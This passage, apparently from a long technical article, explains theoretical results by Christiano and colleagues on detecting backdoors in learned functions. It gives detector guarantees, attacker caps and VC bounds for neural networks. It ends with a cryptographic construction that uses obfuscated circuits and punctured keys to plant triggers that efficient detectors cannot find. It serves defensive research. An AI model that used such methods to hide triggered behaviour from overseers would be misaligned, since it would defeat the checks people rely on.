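The guarantee falls to 1/2 once dε reaches 1/30, while the cap falls to 1/2 only when (d − 1)ε reaches 1. Between those points, the best detector might do barely better than a coin toss or come close to the cap.

Part of the gap comes from round numbers in the proof. If m is close to 1/(4ε) instead of 1/(5ε), the same argument gives a constant close to 12 instead of 15, though the defender then needs many more votes. The detector also does better than its guarantee against the shattered-set attack. In the worked case, the reserve point s has probability 0.999, so almost every sample includes it, and the detector accepts it. On the target points, every detector is right half the time. The learn-and-vote detector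 therefore wins 99.95% of rounds on average over the attacker's choice of f, which is exactly the cap. Any attack that limits its win rate to 98.35% would have to work differently.

### From poisoned data to backdoors

Hanneke and colleagues designed the method for learning when an attacker may replace a fraction η of the n training examples. Their algorithm, Stable Partition and Vote, splits the data into about 7ηn separate blocks of at least 1/(7η) examples each. It uses the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth to make one prediction from each block, then takes a majority vote.

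The attacker can replace at most ηn examples, so it can spoil at most ηn blocks, which is no more than a sixth of them after rounding. If fewer than a sixth of the unspoiled predictions would be wrong on an input, the two kinds of error together make up less than a third of the votes, and the vote is safe. Each block has an error rate of at most 7ηd, so by Markov's inequality the inputs where a sixth or more would be wrong have probability at most 6 × 7ηd = 42ηd. With d = 11 and one example in 10,000 replaced, the algorithm errs on at most 4.6% of test inputs. This upper bound is 1,344 times Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound of ηd/32, and they list narrowing the gap as an open problem.

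Christiano and colleagues couldn't apply this theorem directly. Splitting the data limits a poisoner because each replaced example sits in only one block, but a backdoor changes the function that produces the labels, so any sample may contain changed labels. Their proof therefore replaces the count of spoiled blocks with the probability (m − 1)ε and uses Hoeffding's inequality to control how many samples are affected. The backdoor defender can draw unlimited fresh samples from an oracle, whereas Hanneke and colleagues had to divide a fixed supply, so more votes meant smaller blocks. The backdoor detector also compares its vote with f′(x′), which makes false alarms possible, so the proof has to bound them too.

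The poisoning algorithm can use the margin of the vote on a given input to certify a lower bound on how many examples an attacker would have to replace to change that prediction. The backdoor detector's guarantee is an average over random triggers and gives no such certificate for a single input.

### Detection in polynomial time

The detector is far too slow to run as described. When d = 11, a class can label 2,001 inputs in as many as 5 × 10²⁸ ways, and the graph has a vertex for each labelling. Christiano and colleagues note that the search for suitable arrow directions takes exponential time. For many classes, though, a defender can replace this prediction strategy with an ordinary learning algorithm.

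Leslie Valiant introduced the standard definition of efficient learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. A PAC learning algorithm receives examples labelled by an unknown f in F, an error parameter α and a confidence parameter β. With probability at least 1 − β, it must output a hypothesis h that disagrees with f with probability at most α on inputs from D. The class F is efficiently PAC learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every f and every D in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β. The hypothesis may lie outside F, but it must be computable in polynomial time.

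Christiano and colleagues define efficient detection in a similar way. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ, some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). The detector must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. The definition has to restrict ε because the cap rules out high confidence when ε is large.

They prove that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. To make one prediction, the defender learns a hypothesis with α = β = δ/12 and applies it to x′. The prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/12 + δ/12 = δ/6. This error rate replaces d/m in the earlier calculation, so the term 3d/m becomes δ/2. With slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, the term ½exp(−r/200) is below δ/2, so the detector loses with probability less than δ.

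For a confidence of 99%, the defender trains 922 hypotheses with α and β both set to 1/1,200. The hypotheses don't depend on x′, so the defender can train them once and use them for every later input. Half-spaces are one class where this works, because linear programming can find a flat surface that separates the 1s from the 0s in a sample. (Christiano and colleagues also analyse a detector that samples functions close to f′ instead of learning new ones.)

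The faster detector covers fewer backdoors. A learning algorithm may need many more examples than the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, and larger samples are more likely to contain changed labels. The attacker's allowance ε must then be smaller, perhaps far below 1/d.

### Neural networks

To apply the guarantee or the cap to a neural network, we need the VC dimension of its architecture. The known bounds depend mainly on the numbers of parameters, W, and layers, L. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved that the largest VC dimension of such a network lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, for some constants c and C. For units whose output jumps between fixed values,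 earlier work showed that the largest VC dimension is proportional to W log W, whatever the depth.

For transformers, the networks behind current language models, bounds on the VC dimension also depend on the input length T. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a simplified kind with hard attention, in which each position attends only to the positions that score highest. It proves that the VC dimension is at most of order LW·log(TW) and gives a nearly matching lower bound. Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads weight over all positions. For these, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of order T⁴ for a fixed architecture, but its lower bound grows only in proportion to T, so the true rate remains open.

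These figures can be much larger than ARC's rough estimate of one dimension per parameter, but they assume weights are exact real numbers. Bartlett and colleagues obtain their lower bound by storing labels in the binary digits of the weights and building a network that reads out the right digit for each input. For a network with a billion parameters and 100 layers, their construction needs roughly 140 binary digits per weight, while developers commonly store weights in 16 bits or fewer.

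Finite storage gives a simpler bound on the VC dimension. If the weights take up B bits in total, the architecture can compute at most 2^B different functions. Shattering d inputs requires 2^d functions, so the VC dimension is at most B. At 16 bits per weight, it is at most 16W for any depth and input length. This bound is within a factor of 16 of ARC's estimate.

The next table uses ARC's estimate, d = W. If d were 16W, every value of ε would be 16 times smaller. The largest openly released language models have about a trillion parameters.

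| Parameters | ε for a guarantee of 98.5% | ε at which the guarantee falls to 1/2 | ε at which the cap falls to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 trillion | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

If a model has a trillion parameters, an attacker who chooses D and may change one output in 10¹² can keep every detector from doing better than chance. The 98.5% guarantee applies only if the attacker changes at most one output in 10¹⁵. The guarantee also requires about 200 examples per dimension for each prediction, or 2 × 10¹⁴ examples for a model of this size, and the defender needs at least hundreds of predictions.

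ARC's reply to the objection that VC bounds are weak for neural networks is that the detector itself works by learning, so it benefits whenever learning does better than the bound. This is consistent with the proof, which uses d/m only as an upper limit on the error rate, so a lower actual rate can replace it. Suppose that networks trained on 10 million of f's outputs disagree with f on 0.5% of new inputs, on average. Then, given enough votes, the detector wins at least 98.5% of rounds for any ε up to 2 × 10⁻⁸, even if the network has a trillion parameters. With the VC bound alone, the same guarantee would require an ε 20 million times smaller.

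The improvement holds only for the f and D on which learning goes well. An attacker who can choose both can go back to using a shattered set.

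## Does a random hidden function make detection as hard as the worst case?

The shattered-set attack lets the attacker pick the original function f to suit the detector, which ARC calls a worst-case assumption. Real attackers often have less choice, because they start from whatever network ordinary training produced. To the defender, that network is a random draw from those that training could have produced. In the analogy with AI systems that behave well only in training, nobody picks f to cause harm, but ARC doubts that a defender can assume much about f.

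Christiano and colleagues also define an average-case version of the game, in which f is drawn from a probability distribution P over the class F. The class is ε-defendable on average over P with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ when f is drawn from P. The attacker still chooses f* after seeing the trigger. Whether this version is easier for the defender depends on P.

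### From the average to the worst case

The shattered-set proof gives an upper bound on a strategy's average win probability over random witnesses. The same bound holds for the worst case, because the minimum is at most the average. This step works for any distribution P. Christiano and colleagues use the step again, with a random secret key, to prove a limit on detectors that run in polynomial time.

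The step shows that every strategy has a bad f, but the bad f can differ from one strategy to another. No single f is bad for every strategy, because a defender who knows f wins every round by comparing f(x′) with f′(x′).

The earlier three-point example shows both facts. There the points s, a and b have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, ε is 0.25, and the four witnesses all label s with 0. The table gives the win probability of five strategies against each witness. The strategy "Compare with 001" accepts when f′(x′) equals the label that 001 gives to x′.

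| Strategy | f = 000 | f = 001 | f = 010 | f = 011 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Compare with 000 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Compare with 001 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Compare with 010 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Compare with 011 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Every row averages 0.75, the cap, so no strategy can have a minimum above 0.75. But every column contains a 1, so an attacker who always used 000 would lose every round to a defender who had guessed this.

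An attacker who draws f at random from the four witnesses doesn't need to know the defender's strategy, because the random draw limits every strategy to 0.75 on average. Keeping the detector secret therefore doesn't help against the shattered-set attack.

Proofs about learning use the same step. A PAC learner has to succeed on every target function in the class, so to prove that learning is hard, it is enough to show that every learner fails on at least one target. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that proofs based on cryptography establish more, because they supply a distribution of targets on which learning is hard on average. The backdoor proofs do the same. The learning-theory counterpart of average-case defendability is heuristic learnability, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines as success on average over both a random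 target function and a random input.

### Random functions that are easy to defend

If the worst-case cap is high, the average can be high too, but we can infer little about the average over a particular P from a low worst-case cap. Suppose F contains all 2,048 labellings of 11 points, D is uniform over the points, and ε is 0.1. If the attacker changes one label, the new function disagrees with f on a point drawn from D with probability 1/11, or about 0.091, which is within ε. Changing two labels exceeds ε. The attacker therefore has exactly one valid f* for each trigger, the function that differs from f only at that trigger.

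In the worst case, no detector for this class does better than 1/2. The table shows the best detector's average performance for several distributions, assuming the defender knows P.

| Distribution P of the original function | Best average win probability |
|---|---|
| Always the all-zero function | 1 |
| All-zero with probability 0.5, otherwise uniform | 0.75 |
| Each label is 1 with probability 0.1, independently | 0.9 |
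| Uniform over labellings with an even number of 1s | 1 |
| Uniform over all 2,048 labellings | 0.5 |

If f is always the all-zero function, the defender can reject whenever x′ has label 1 and never be wrong. But if f is drawn uniformly at random, no detector can be right with probability above 1/2 against the simplest version of the shattered-set attack.

Now mix the two, so that f is the all-zero function with probability λ and otherwise comes from the uniform distribution. The best the defender can hope for is to win every round of the first kind and half the rounds of the second kind, which gives at most

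λ + (1 − λ)/2.

The defender can reach this bound by accepting if f′ is the all-zero function, rejecting if its only 1 is at x′, and tossing a coin otherwise. At λ = 0.9, the defender wins 95% of rounds this way, even though P gives each of the 2,048 labellings some chance of being f.

Since f′ agrees with f on the ten points other than x′, the defender knows ten of f's labels and has to guess the eleventh. In each of the remaining rows, the best win probability is the chance of guessing it correctly. When each label is independently 1 with probability 0.1, the other ten labels don't help, but guessing 0 is right 90% of the time.

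A defender can win every round when the function is drawn uniformly from the labellings with an even number of 1s, although this distribution looks much harder. It has 1,024 functions, and any ten labels are independent fair coin tosses, but those ten determine the eleventh. Every valid f* has an odd number of 1s, so the defender can detect it by counting them. Halving the number of possible functions therefore raises the best win probability from 1/2 to 1.

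So a random f is hard to defend only if P leaves each label uncertain even when the other labels are known. We can't determine this from the VC dimension, because the class, and therefore its VC dimension, is the same in all five rows.

### The hardest distribution

Some P may still be as hard as the worst case. In the three-point example, the uniform distribution over witnesses is that hard. No strategy averages more than 0.75 against it, and a defender can guarantee 0.75 against every f by always accepting.

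Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this was not a coincidence. It applies to games where one player's gain is the other's loss and each has finitely many plans. If both players can choose their plans at random, the highest average result that one player can guarantee equals the lowest average result that the other can limit them to.

Andrew Yao applied the theorem to algorithms in 1977. *On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle* derives his result by treating the choice of an algorithm as one player's move and the choice of an input as the other's. A random choice among deterministic algorithms is a randomised algorithm, and a random choice of input is an input distribution. Yao's principle is that the best worst-case performance of a randomised algorithm equals the best performance of a deterministic algorithm on the hardest input distribution. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum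 Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* states the result for any finite classes of programs and inputs.

In the backdoor game, suppose D is fixed and the defender knows it. The example oracle is then useless, because the defender can generate samples from D directly. A deterministic detector assigns "accept" or "reject" to each possible pair of function and input, so there are finitely many detectors. An attacker's plan specifies f and an f* for each possible trigger, so there are finitely many plans too.

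The theorem therefore gives the attacker a random plan against which no detector can average more than the best worst-case confidence for this D. Let P be the distribution of f in that plan. The best worst-case detector averages at least that confidence over P, so the best average confidence over P equals the best worst-case confidence. This conclusion follows from applying von Neumann's theorem to Christiano and colleagues' game, though they don't draw it. It doesn't immediately extend to their full definition, in which the attacker can choose any of infinitely many distributions D and the defender only sees samples.

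The hardest distribution for one error level may be a poor choice for another. Ben-David and Blais (2020), in *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms*, point out that Yao's principle supplies a separate distribution for each error level. A distribution may make it hard to be right two-thirds of the time but trivial to be right slightly more than half the time, for example if it produces a very easy input with some small probability. The mixture with λ = 0.01 behaves like this. No detector can win more than 50.5% of rounds, but a detector can win 50.4% by recognising only the all-zero function and its one-point changes.

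Ben-David and Blais prove that, in several models of computation, a single distribution is hard at every level. One of these models counts the input bits an algorithm reads. Their models don't include backdoor detection with a time limit, so a distribution that limits one class of fast detectors may need replacing when the time limit changes.

### Why the converse can fail for fast detectors

The averaging step works equally well for fast and slow detectors, because it applies to one strategy at a time. The minimax theorem requires more care. Suppose that for every P, some polynomial-time detector wins 99% of rounds on average. We want to conclude that one polynomial-time detector wins about 99% of rounds against every f.

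The theorem proves that some random mixture of detectors does this, but gives no method for finding it. Vadhan and Zheng (2013), in *A Uniform Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography*, explain that the relevant games have exponentially many plans, so an algorithm cannot in general find the best mixture in polynomial time. Arguments of this kind usually prove that a suitable circuit exists for each input length, but don't provide a single program that works for all lengths.

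The comparison strategies in the three-point example show how this can go wrong. Each is fast and perfect against its own f, but only because that f is written into it. If f takes 1,000 bits to describe, there could be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such strategies, and the defender can know that a good one exists for each f without knowing which to run.

Vadhan and Zheng show that the converse holds under extra conditions. Their procedure starts with a distribution over the attacker's plans, and a helper supplies a strategy that does well against it. The procedure then shifts weight toward the plans that this strategy does badly against, and repeats. At the end, the defender picks one of the collected strategies at random. If the attacker's plan were just a choice of one function from 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 100,000 rounds would bring the result to within a constant multiple of 0.1 of what the helper achieved.

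The number of rounds is manageable because it grows with the length of a description rather than with the number of functions. But the helper must efficiently produce a good detector for every distribution that comes up, and the procedure must be able to work with those distributions. Assuming that a good detector exists for every P doesn't guarantee either condition.

The same gap appears throughout complexity theory. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A central problem, according to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), is whether all NP problems must have fast worst-case algorithms if they all have fast average-case ones.

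For learning, a weak average-case guarantee can be strengthened. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* notes that if polynomial-size circuits can be predicted slightly better than by random guessing for all efficiently generated distributions of targets and inputs, then they can also be predicted with small error. But the targets still come from a distribution, so this doesn't give a worst-case guarantee.

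### A detector that resamples the function

A defender with unlimited computing time can use a distribution over functions directly. Christiano and colleagues give a detector that draws a random function close to f′ and checks whether the two functions give x′ the same label. They credit an earlier version of the results to Dmitry Vaintrob.

Write |h − f| for the probability that h and f disagree on an input from D. The defender chooses a prior P, which is a probability distribution over F, and a positive whole number m. For any function f, define a new distribution Q_f by

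Q_f(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−m|h − f|).

The symbol ∝ means the weights on the right are rescaled to sum to 1. Physicists call a distribution with exponentially falling weights a Boltzmann distribution, and m acts as an inverse temperature. The detector has two steps.

1. It draws one function h from Q_f′.
2. It accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′) and rejects otherwise.

A larger m concentrates the draw more tightly around f′. At m = 5,000, a function that disagrees with f′ on one input in 5,000 keeps 37% of its prior weight, while one that disagrees on one in 500 keeps less than 0.01%. The weight exp(−m|h − f|) is close to the probability that h and f agree on m random inputs, so m acts roughly like a number of examples.

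The detector loses only if h(x′) ≠ f(x′). In a clean round, this holds because f′ is f. In a valid backdoored round, f*(x*) is the opposite of f(x*), so the detector rejects exactly when h(x*) equals f(x*).

To bound this probability, we need to know how much the attacker can distort the draw by replacing f with f*. The two functions are at most ε apart, so by the triangle inequality |h − f| and |h − f*| differ by at most ε for every h. Each weight therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(mε), and so does the total by which we rescale the weights. Together these give

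Q_f*(h) ≤ exp(2mε) · Q_f(h) for every h.

This bound holds even though the attacker has designed f* around x*. It allows us to replace Q_f* with Q_f, which doesn't depend on the trigger, at the cost of the factor exp(2mε). The input x′ has distribution D in both kinds of round, so

P(detector loses) ≤ exp(2mε) · (average of |h − f| for h drawn from Q_f).

As with the learn-and-vote detector, the proof needs the attacker to fix f before the random draw of x*.

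### The guarantee on average

The remaining task is to show that h is usually close to f. Let Z be the average of exp(−m|h − f|) over functions h drawn from the prior P. Because t·log(1/t) is a concave function of t, Jensen's inequality gives

average of |h − f| under Q_f ≤ log(1/Z)/m.

Here log is the natural logarithm. Z is at least the probability that a random h from P gives m random inputs the same labels as f does. If many functions in the prior share those labels, then log(1/Z) is small, and so is the detector's error.

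If f also comes from P, the average of log(1/Z) over f is at most the entropy of the labels on m random inputs, which measures how unpredictable those labels are. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (em/d)^d ways. The entropy is at most the logarithm of this number, so the average distance is at most (d/m)·log(em/d).

The table shows the resulting bounds for d = 11 and ε = 0.0001, on average over P.

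| m | Average distance of h from f, at most | Factor exp(2mε) | Probability of losing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 1.22 | 7.4% |
| 5,000 | 1.6% | 2.72 | 4.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.47% | 54.6 | 25.5% |

A small m lets h wander too far from f, and a large m lets the attacker distort the draw too much. Christiano and colleagues set m = 1/ε and conclude that, for every prior P and every ε up to 1/(2d), the detector wins on average over P with confidence at least

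1 − O(dε·log(1/(dε))).

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. At m = 5,000, the resampling detector's average-case guarantee is 95.7%. The learn-and-vote detector's guarantee is 98.35% and holds for every f. The resampling detector's guarantee is therefore weaker if all we know is the VC dimension.

The bound can be stronger when the functions in P vary less than the class allows. Suppose ε is one in a million, m is 500,000, and the labels of m random inputs have an entropy of 1,000 nats (about 1,440 bits). Then h differs from f on at most 0.2% of inputs on average, and the detector loses at most 0.54% of rounds, however large d is.

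A defender can also check how well the detector is working on the function at hand, without knowing P's entropy or the worst case. They measure the average distance η between f′ and functions drawn from Q_f′. Applying the earlier bound a second time shows that the detector's probability of losing against the true f is at most exp(4mε)·(η + ε). With ε still at one in a million, m = 250,000 and η = 0.1%, this is about 0.27%. (Christiano and colleagues print exp(mε) in two of the supporting statements where their own bound gives exp(2mε), which changes only the constants.)

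### Priors that work for every function

It's less obvious that the detector can succeed when the attacker chooses f, because the prior may give that f almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same order, 1 − O(dε·log(1/(dε))), for two special priors. They state the theorem "on average over P", but their proof holds for every f in the class.

One is the maximum-entropy prior, which makes the labels of m random inputs as unpredictable as possible. A function's surprise is the average of log(1/probability) for its labels under this prior. If some function f had higher surprise than the average over the prior, moving a little probability to f would raise the entropy, which is impossible at the maximum. So no function has above-average surprise, and the average-case bound on log(1/Z) applies to every function.

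The other prior comes from a random procedure. It draws m inputs from D, lists the labellings that functions in F give them, picks one labelling uniformly, and returns any function that produces it. For each f, the chance of picking f's labelling is at least one divided by the number of labellings. With 99% probability over the sample, every function that matches f on all m inputs is within O((d/m)·log(m/d)) of f. The prior therefore puts enough probability on functions near f that log(1/Z) is O(d·log(m/d)).

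Both priors depend on D, but for a finite class we can use a cruder prior that doesn't. Z is at least P(f), since f is at distance 0 from itself, so the average distance is at most log(1/P(f))/m. If functions have B-bit descriptions and the prior picks a description uniformly, this is at most 0.69B/m for every f. Setting m = 1/(2ε) then gives a probability of losing of at most 3.8Bε. For a network with 16-bit weights, this bound is about 60ε per parameter, compared with 15ε per parameter for the learn-and-vote detector under ARC's estimate of the VC dimension.

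### The extra logarithm

The resampling detector's guarantee has a factor of log(1/(dε)) that is absent from the learn-and-vote detector's guarantee. Christiano and colleagues show that no choice of prior can remove this factor from this analysis.

Their example is a class of VC dimension at most d, taken from earlier work by Gentile and Helmbold, with a suitable distribution D. The class has (1/α)^d functions, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and any two are between 2α and a constant multiple of α apart. Functions drawn from Q_f can be within α of f on average only if Q_f puts at least half its probability on f itself, because every other function is at least 2α away.

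The exponential weights increase the probability of f relative to the others by a factor of at most exp(O(mα)), since they are all close to f. There are so many functions that every prior gives some f a probability as small as α raised to a power proportional to d. To raise that probability to one half, mα must be at least of order d·log(1/α). Solving for α gives an error of order (d/m)·log(m/d), which matches the upper bound. Under a uniform prior, every function has this small probability, so the average error over f is as bad as the worst case.

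Christiano and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the Boltzmann distribution never fully updates on the examples. A learner that assumes every label is correct discards any function that disagrees with even one example, whereas the distribution's exponential weights only make such functions less likely, as if some labels might be wrong.

The same detector might have a better guarantee than this result proves. Its loss rate in clean rounds is exactly the average distance between h and f, so removing the logarithm would require a larger m. The bound exp(2mε) on the attacker's influence would then be too weak to be useful, but the attacker's actual influence might be smaller than the bound.

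The weaker guarantee may be acceptable in practice because the resampling detector needs only one draw, whereas learn-and-vote needs many newly trained models. An exact draw isn't feasible for a large network, but Christiano and colleagues suggest approximating it by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters of f′, which avoids training from scratch. They also hope that such a detector could catch a backdoor that was already in f, because small changes to f barely affect Q_f. Their theorems don't cover this case, since in the game the defender should accept every clean pair.

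### Random witnesses and the worst function

For the class as a whole, the guarantee without the logarithm gives the sharper comparison. Under it, the learn-and-vote detector loses at most a 15dε fraction of rounds, whatever distribution D and function f the attacker chooses. When the attacker uses the shattered-set distribution and draws f uniformly from the witnesses, every detector loses at least a (d − 1)ε/2 fraction of rounds on average, for ε up to 1/(d − 1).

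Drawing f at random from the witnesses therefore makes detection as hard as the worst case, up to a constant factor. If an attacker has this D and can draw f this way, choosing D and f to suit the detector can raise the best detector's loss rate by at most the factor between the guarantee and the cap, which is about 30 for large d.

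## Obfuscated circuits: a cap on detectors with limited computing time

The guarantees and caps so far mostly apply to defenders with unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a time limit can remove almost all of the defender's advantage over guessing. Their theorem is about Boolean circuits, which compute a label from n input bits with AND, OR and NOT gates. The class contains every such circuit with at most a certain number of gates, where that limit is a polynomial in n.

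The theorem assumes that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist, two cryptographic notions that we define below. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time strategy beats guessing by a noticeable margin. For every such strategy and every polynomial p, the probability of winning against the worst attacker is less than 1/2 + 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

The attacker needs only ε = 2⁻ⁿ, which under the uniform distribution lets f* differ from f on a single input, the trigger. No valid backdoor can be smaller. A class counts as efficiently defendable even if the defender succeeds only when ε is below some inverse polynomial in n, such as 1/n¹⁰. But 2⁻ⁿ is below every inverse polynomial once n is large, so no such restriction makes this class efficiently defendable.

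### Functions that look random

A one-way function is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output on a random input, no polynomial-time procedure has a noticeable chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer.

A pseudorandom function is a family of functions C_K, one for each key K. K is a string of n random bits, and C_K labels each input 0 or 1. Anyone who has K can compute these labels quickly. Someone without K, who can only ask for the labels of chosen inputs, can't efficiently distinguish C_K from a table of 2ⁿ independent coin tosses.

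Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such a family with a pseudorandom generator, which turns one random seed into two seeds that look random and independent. Any one-way function is enough to build the generator. The key is the seed at the root of a binary tree, and applying the generator to the seed at any node gives the seeds of that node's two children. To label an input, one follows its bits down the tree, going left for 0 and right for 1, and takes the first bit of the seed at the end.

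The backdoor proof also needs a way to puncture a key at one input x*. The punctured key, Punc(K, x*), still gives the label C_K(y) for every input y other than x*. C_K(x*) looks like a fresh coin toss to someone who has only the punctured key.

The tree makes the key easy to puncture. With three-bit inputs and x* = 011, the punctured key consists of the seeds at nodes 1, 00 and 010. The seed at 1 gives the labels of the four inputs that begin with 1, the seed at 00 gives the labels of 000 and 001, and the seed at 010 gives the label of 010. The path to 011 passes through none of these nodes. For 128-bit inputs, a punctured key contains 128 seeds, one for each branch that leaves the path to x*.

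### Circuits that hide how they work

An indistinguishability obfuscator is a randomised polynomial-time program that rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time procedure can determine from the rewritten version which one the obfuscator started with.

For example, one circuit might compute "a and b" and another "not (not a or not b)". Once we add idle gates to the smaller circuit to make the sizes equal, their obfuscated versions look alike. The obfuscator isn't guaranteed to hide anything that the circuit's behaviour reveals. If a circuit outputs 0 on every input we try, the obfuscated version does too.

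The shattered-set attacker hid the origin of f* similarly, by using the alphabetically first description of each labelling. Replacing a circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and behaviour would hide its origin perfectly, because all circuits of that size and behaviour would be replaced by the same one. But finding that circuit could take exponential time, and the proof below requires a fast obfuscator.

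### The attack

1. The attacker makes D uniform over the 2ⁿ inputs, draws a random key K and obfuscates the circuit for C_K. The result is f.
2. A random draw fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker punctures K at x* and writes a circuit that uses the punctured key on every other input. At x*, the circuit outputs a stored bit, which is the opposite of C_K(x*). The attacker obfuscates this circuit, and the result is f*.

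The backdoored function f* is 2⁻ⁿ-valid because it differs from f only at x*. Christiano and colleagues use an intermediate circuit, which appears only in the proof, to show that an efficient defender can't distinguish (f, x) from (f*, x*). Like f*, this circuit contains the punctured key, but it stores the correct label at x*.

| Circuit, before obfuscation | Labels away from x* | Label at x* |
|---|---|---|
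| Original | Computed with K | C_K(x*), computed with K |
| Intermediate | Computed with the punctured key | C_K(x*), stored |
| Backdoored | Computed with the punctured key | 1 − C_K(x*), stored |

The original and intermediate circuits behave identically but contain different keys. The intermediate and backdoored circuits contain the same punctured key but store opposite bits. In cryptography, a hybrid argument is a proof that moves between two distributions through intermediate ones.

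### The three links

The proof starts from the clean pair (f, x) and replaces x with x*. The pair's distribution stays the same because x and x* are both uniformly random and independent of f. This step needs no cryptographic assumption, but it relies on the rule that the trigger is random.

Next, the proof replaces the original circuit with the intermediate one. They compute the same function, so the obfuscator guarantees that an efficient defender can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. The two circuits must have the same size, so the attacker adds idle gates to the original before obfuscating it. Knowing x*, or even K, doesn't help the defender, because the guarantee holds even against someone who knows both unobfuscated circuits.

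The last link flips the stored bit, which changes the function, so here the proof relies on puncturing. Someone with only the punctured key can't distinguish C_K(x*) from a uniformly random bit. Flipping such a bit leaves it uniformly random, so they can't distinguish C_K(x*) from 1 − C_K(x*) either.

Suppose a detector accepts the intermediate pair 60% of the time and the backdoored pair 50% of the time. We could then use it to attack the punctured key. Given x*, the punctured key and a bit b, we want to know whether b is C_K(x*) or a coin toss. We store b in the circuit, obfuscate the circuit and run the detector. If b is C_K(x*), the detector accepts 60% of the time. If b is a coin toss, it equals C_K(x*) half the time, so the detector accepts 55% of the time, the average of 60% and 50%. This five-percentage-point gap would contradict the security of the punctured key.

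The detector may also request labelled examples during this test. We can supply them by drawing random inputs and labelling them with the circuit we have just built.

The whole test must run in polynomial time, because the punctured key is secure only against polynomial-time attacks. The obfuscator therefore has to be efficient, even though the game allows the attacker unlimited computing time. If we replaced the obfuscator's output with the alphabetically first equivalent circuit, the second link would still hold, but building the test might take exponential time, so the third link would no longer follow.

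A detector's win probability is 1/2 plus half the difference between its acceptance rates on clean and backdoored pairs. That difference is at most the sum of the differences across the three links. The first difference is zero, and the other two shrink faster than any inverse polynomial in n. This bounds the detector's average win probability over random keys, so for each efficient detector there is some f against which it does no better than the bound.

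### What each ingredient hides

Without obfuscation, the defender could read the circuit, find the stored exception for x* and reject. Obfuscation is not enough if the original function is predictable. Suppose f outputs 0 on every input and the attacker adds an obfuscated exception at x*. The defender can run f* on a few hundred random inputs, get 0 each time, and reject because f* outputs 1 on x*. The pseudorandom function prevents this, because the labels of other inputs don't help an efficient defender predict the label of x*.

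The key must be random because a defender could build any fixed key into the detector. It must also stay hidden inside f′, because a defender who recovered K could calculate the correct label of x′. The proof therefore implies that no efficient procedure can recover K from f with noticeable probability.

Puncturing matters more to the proof than to the attack. The attacker could instead obfuscate a circuit that contains all of K and reverses the label at x*. This circuit computes the same function as the punctured version, so at equal size their obfuscations are indistinguishable. But the proof has to use the punctured version, because anyone who has all of K can calculate C_K(x*), so the value doesn't look random to them. ARC suggests that a private puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured keys hide the input at which they were punctured, might also suffice for the construction.

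### The same game with unlimited time

A defender with unlimited time wins this game almost every time. Polynomial-size circuits have descriptions of polynomial length, and the VC dimension d is at most the number of bits in a description. Suppose n = 128, ε = 2⁻¹²⁸, and the descriptions are a trillion bits long. Then the learn-and-vote detector loses with probability at most 15dε, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁶. This bound holds against every attacker, including one who uses obfuscation.

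An unlimited defender can also search for the key in this particular attack. It runs f′ on every input other than x′, tries all 2ⁿ keys and keeps those that give the same labels. It then compares f′(x′) with the label that a matching key gives x′. Two matching keys might disagree about x′, but this rarely matters. There are at most 2ⁿ functions C_K, so their VC dimension is at most n. If the defender resolves disagreements with the prediction strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, it predicts the wrong label for at most n of the 2ⁿ inputs.

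The defender has all the information needed to win. The total variation distance between (f, x) and (f*, x*) is nearly 1, compared with 0 in the shattered-set attack, where a separate coin toss decides each target point's label. With obfuscated circuits, n random bits determine all 2ⁿ labels, and the other labels almost always determine the missing one, but working it out is difficult.

With 128-bit keys, a machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A faster method is conceivable, but the cryptographic assumptions exclude it. An efficient defender could run learn-and-vote with a polynomial number of examples, but the examples would look like coin tosses and the predictions would be right about half the time.

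The theorem describes what happens as n grows. It doesn't give an upper bound on the win rate for any particular n, such as n = 128.

### How secure the assumptions are

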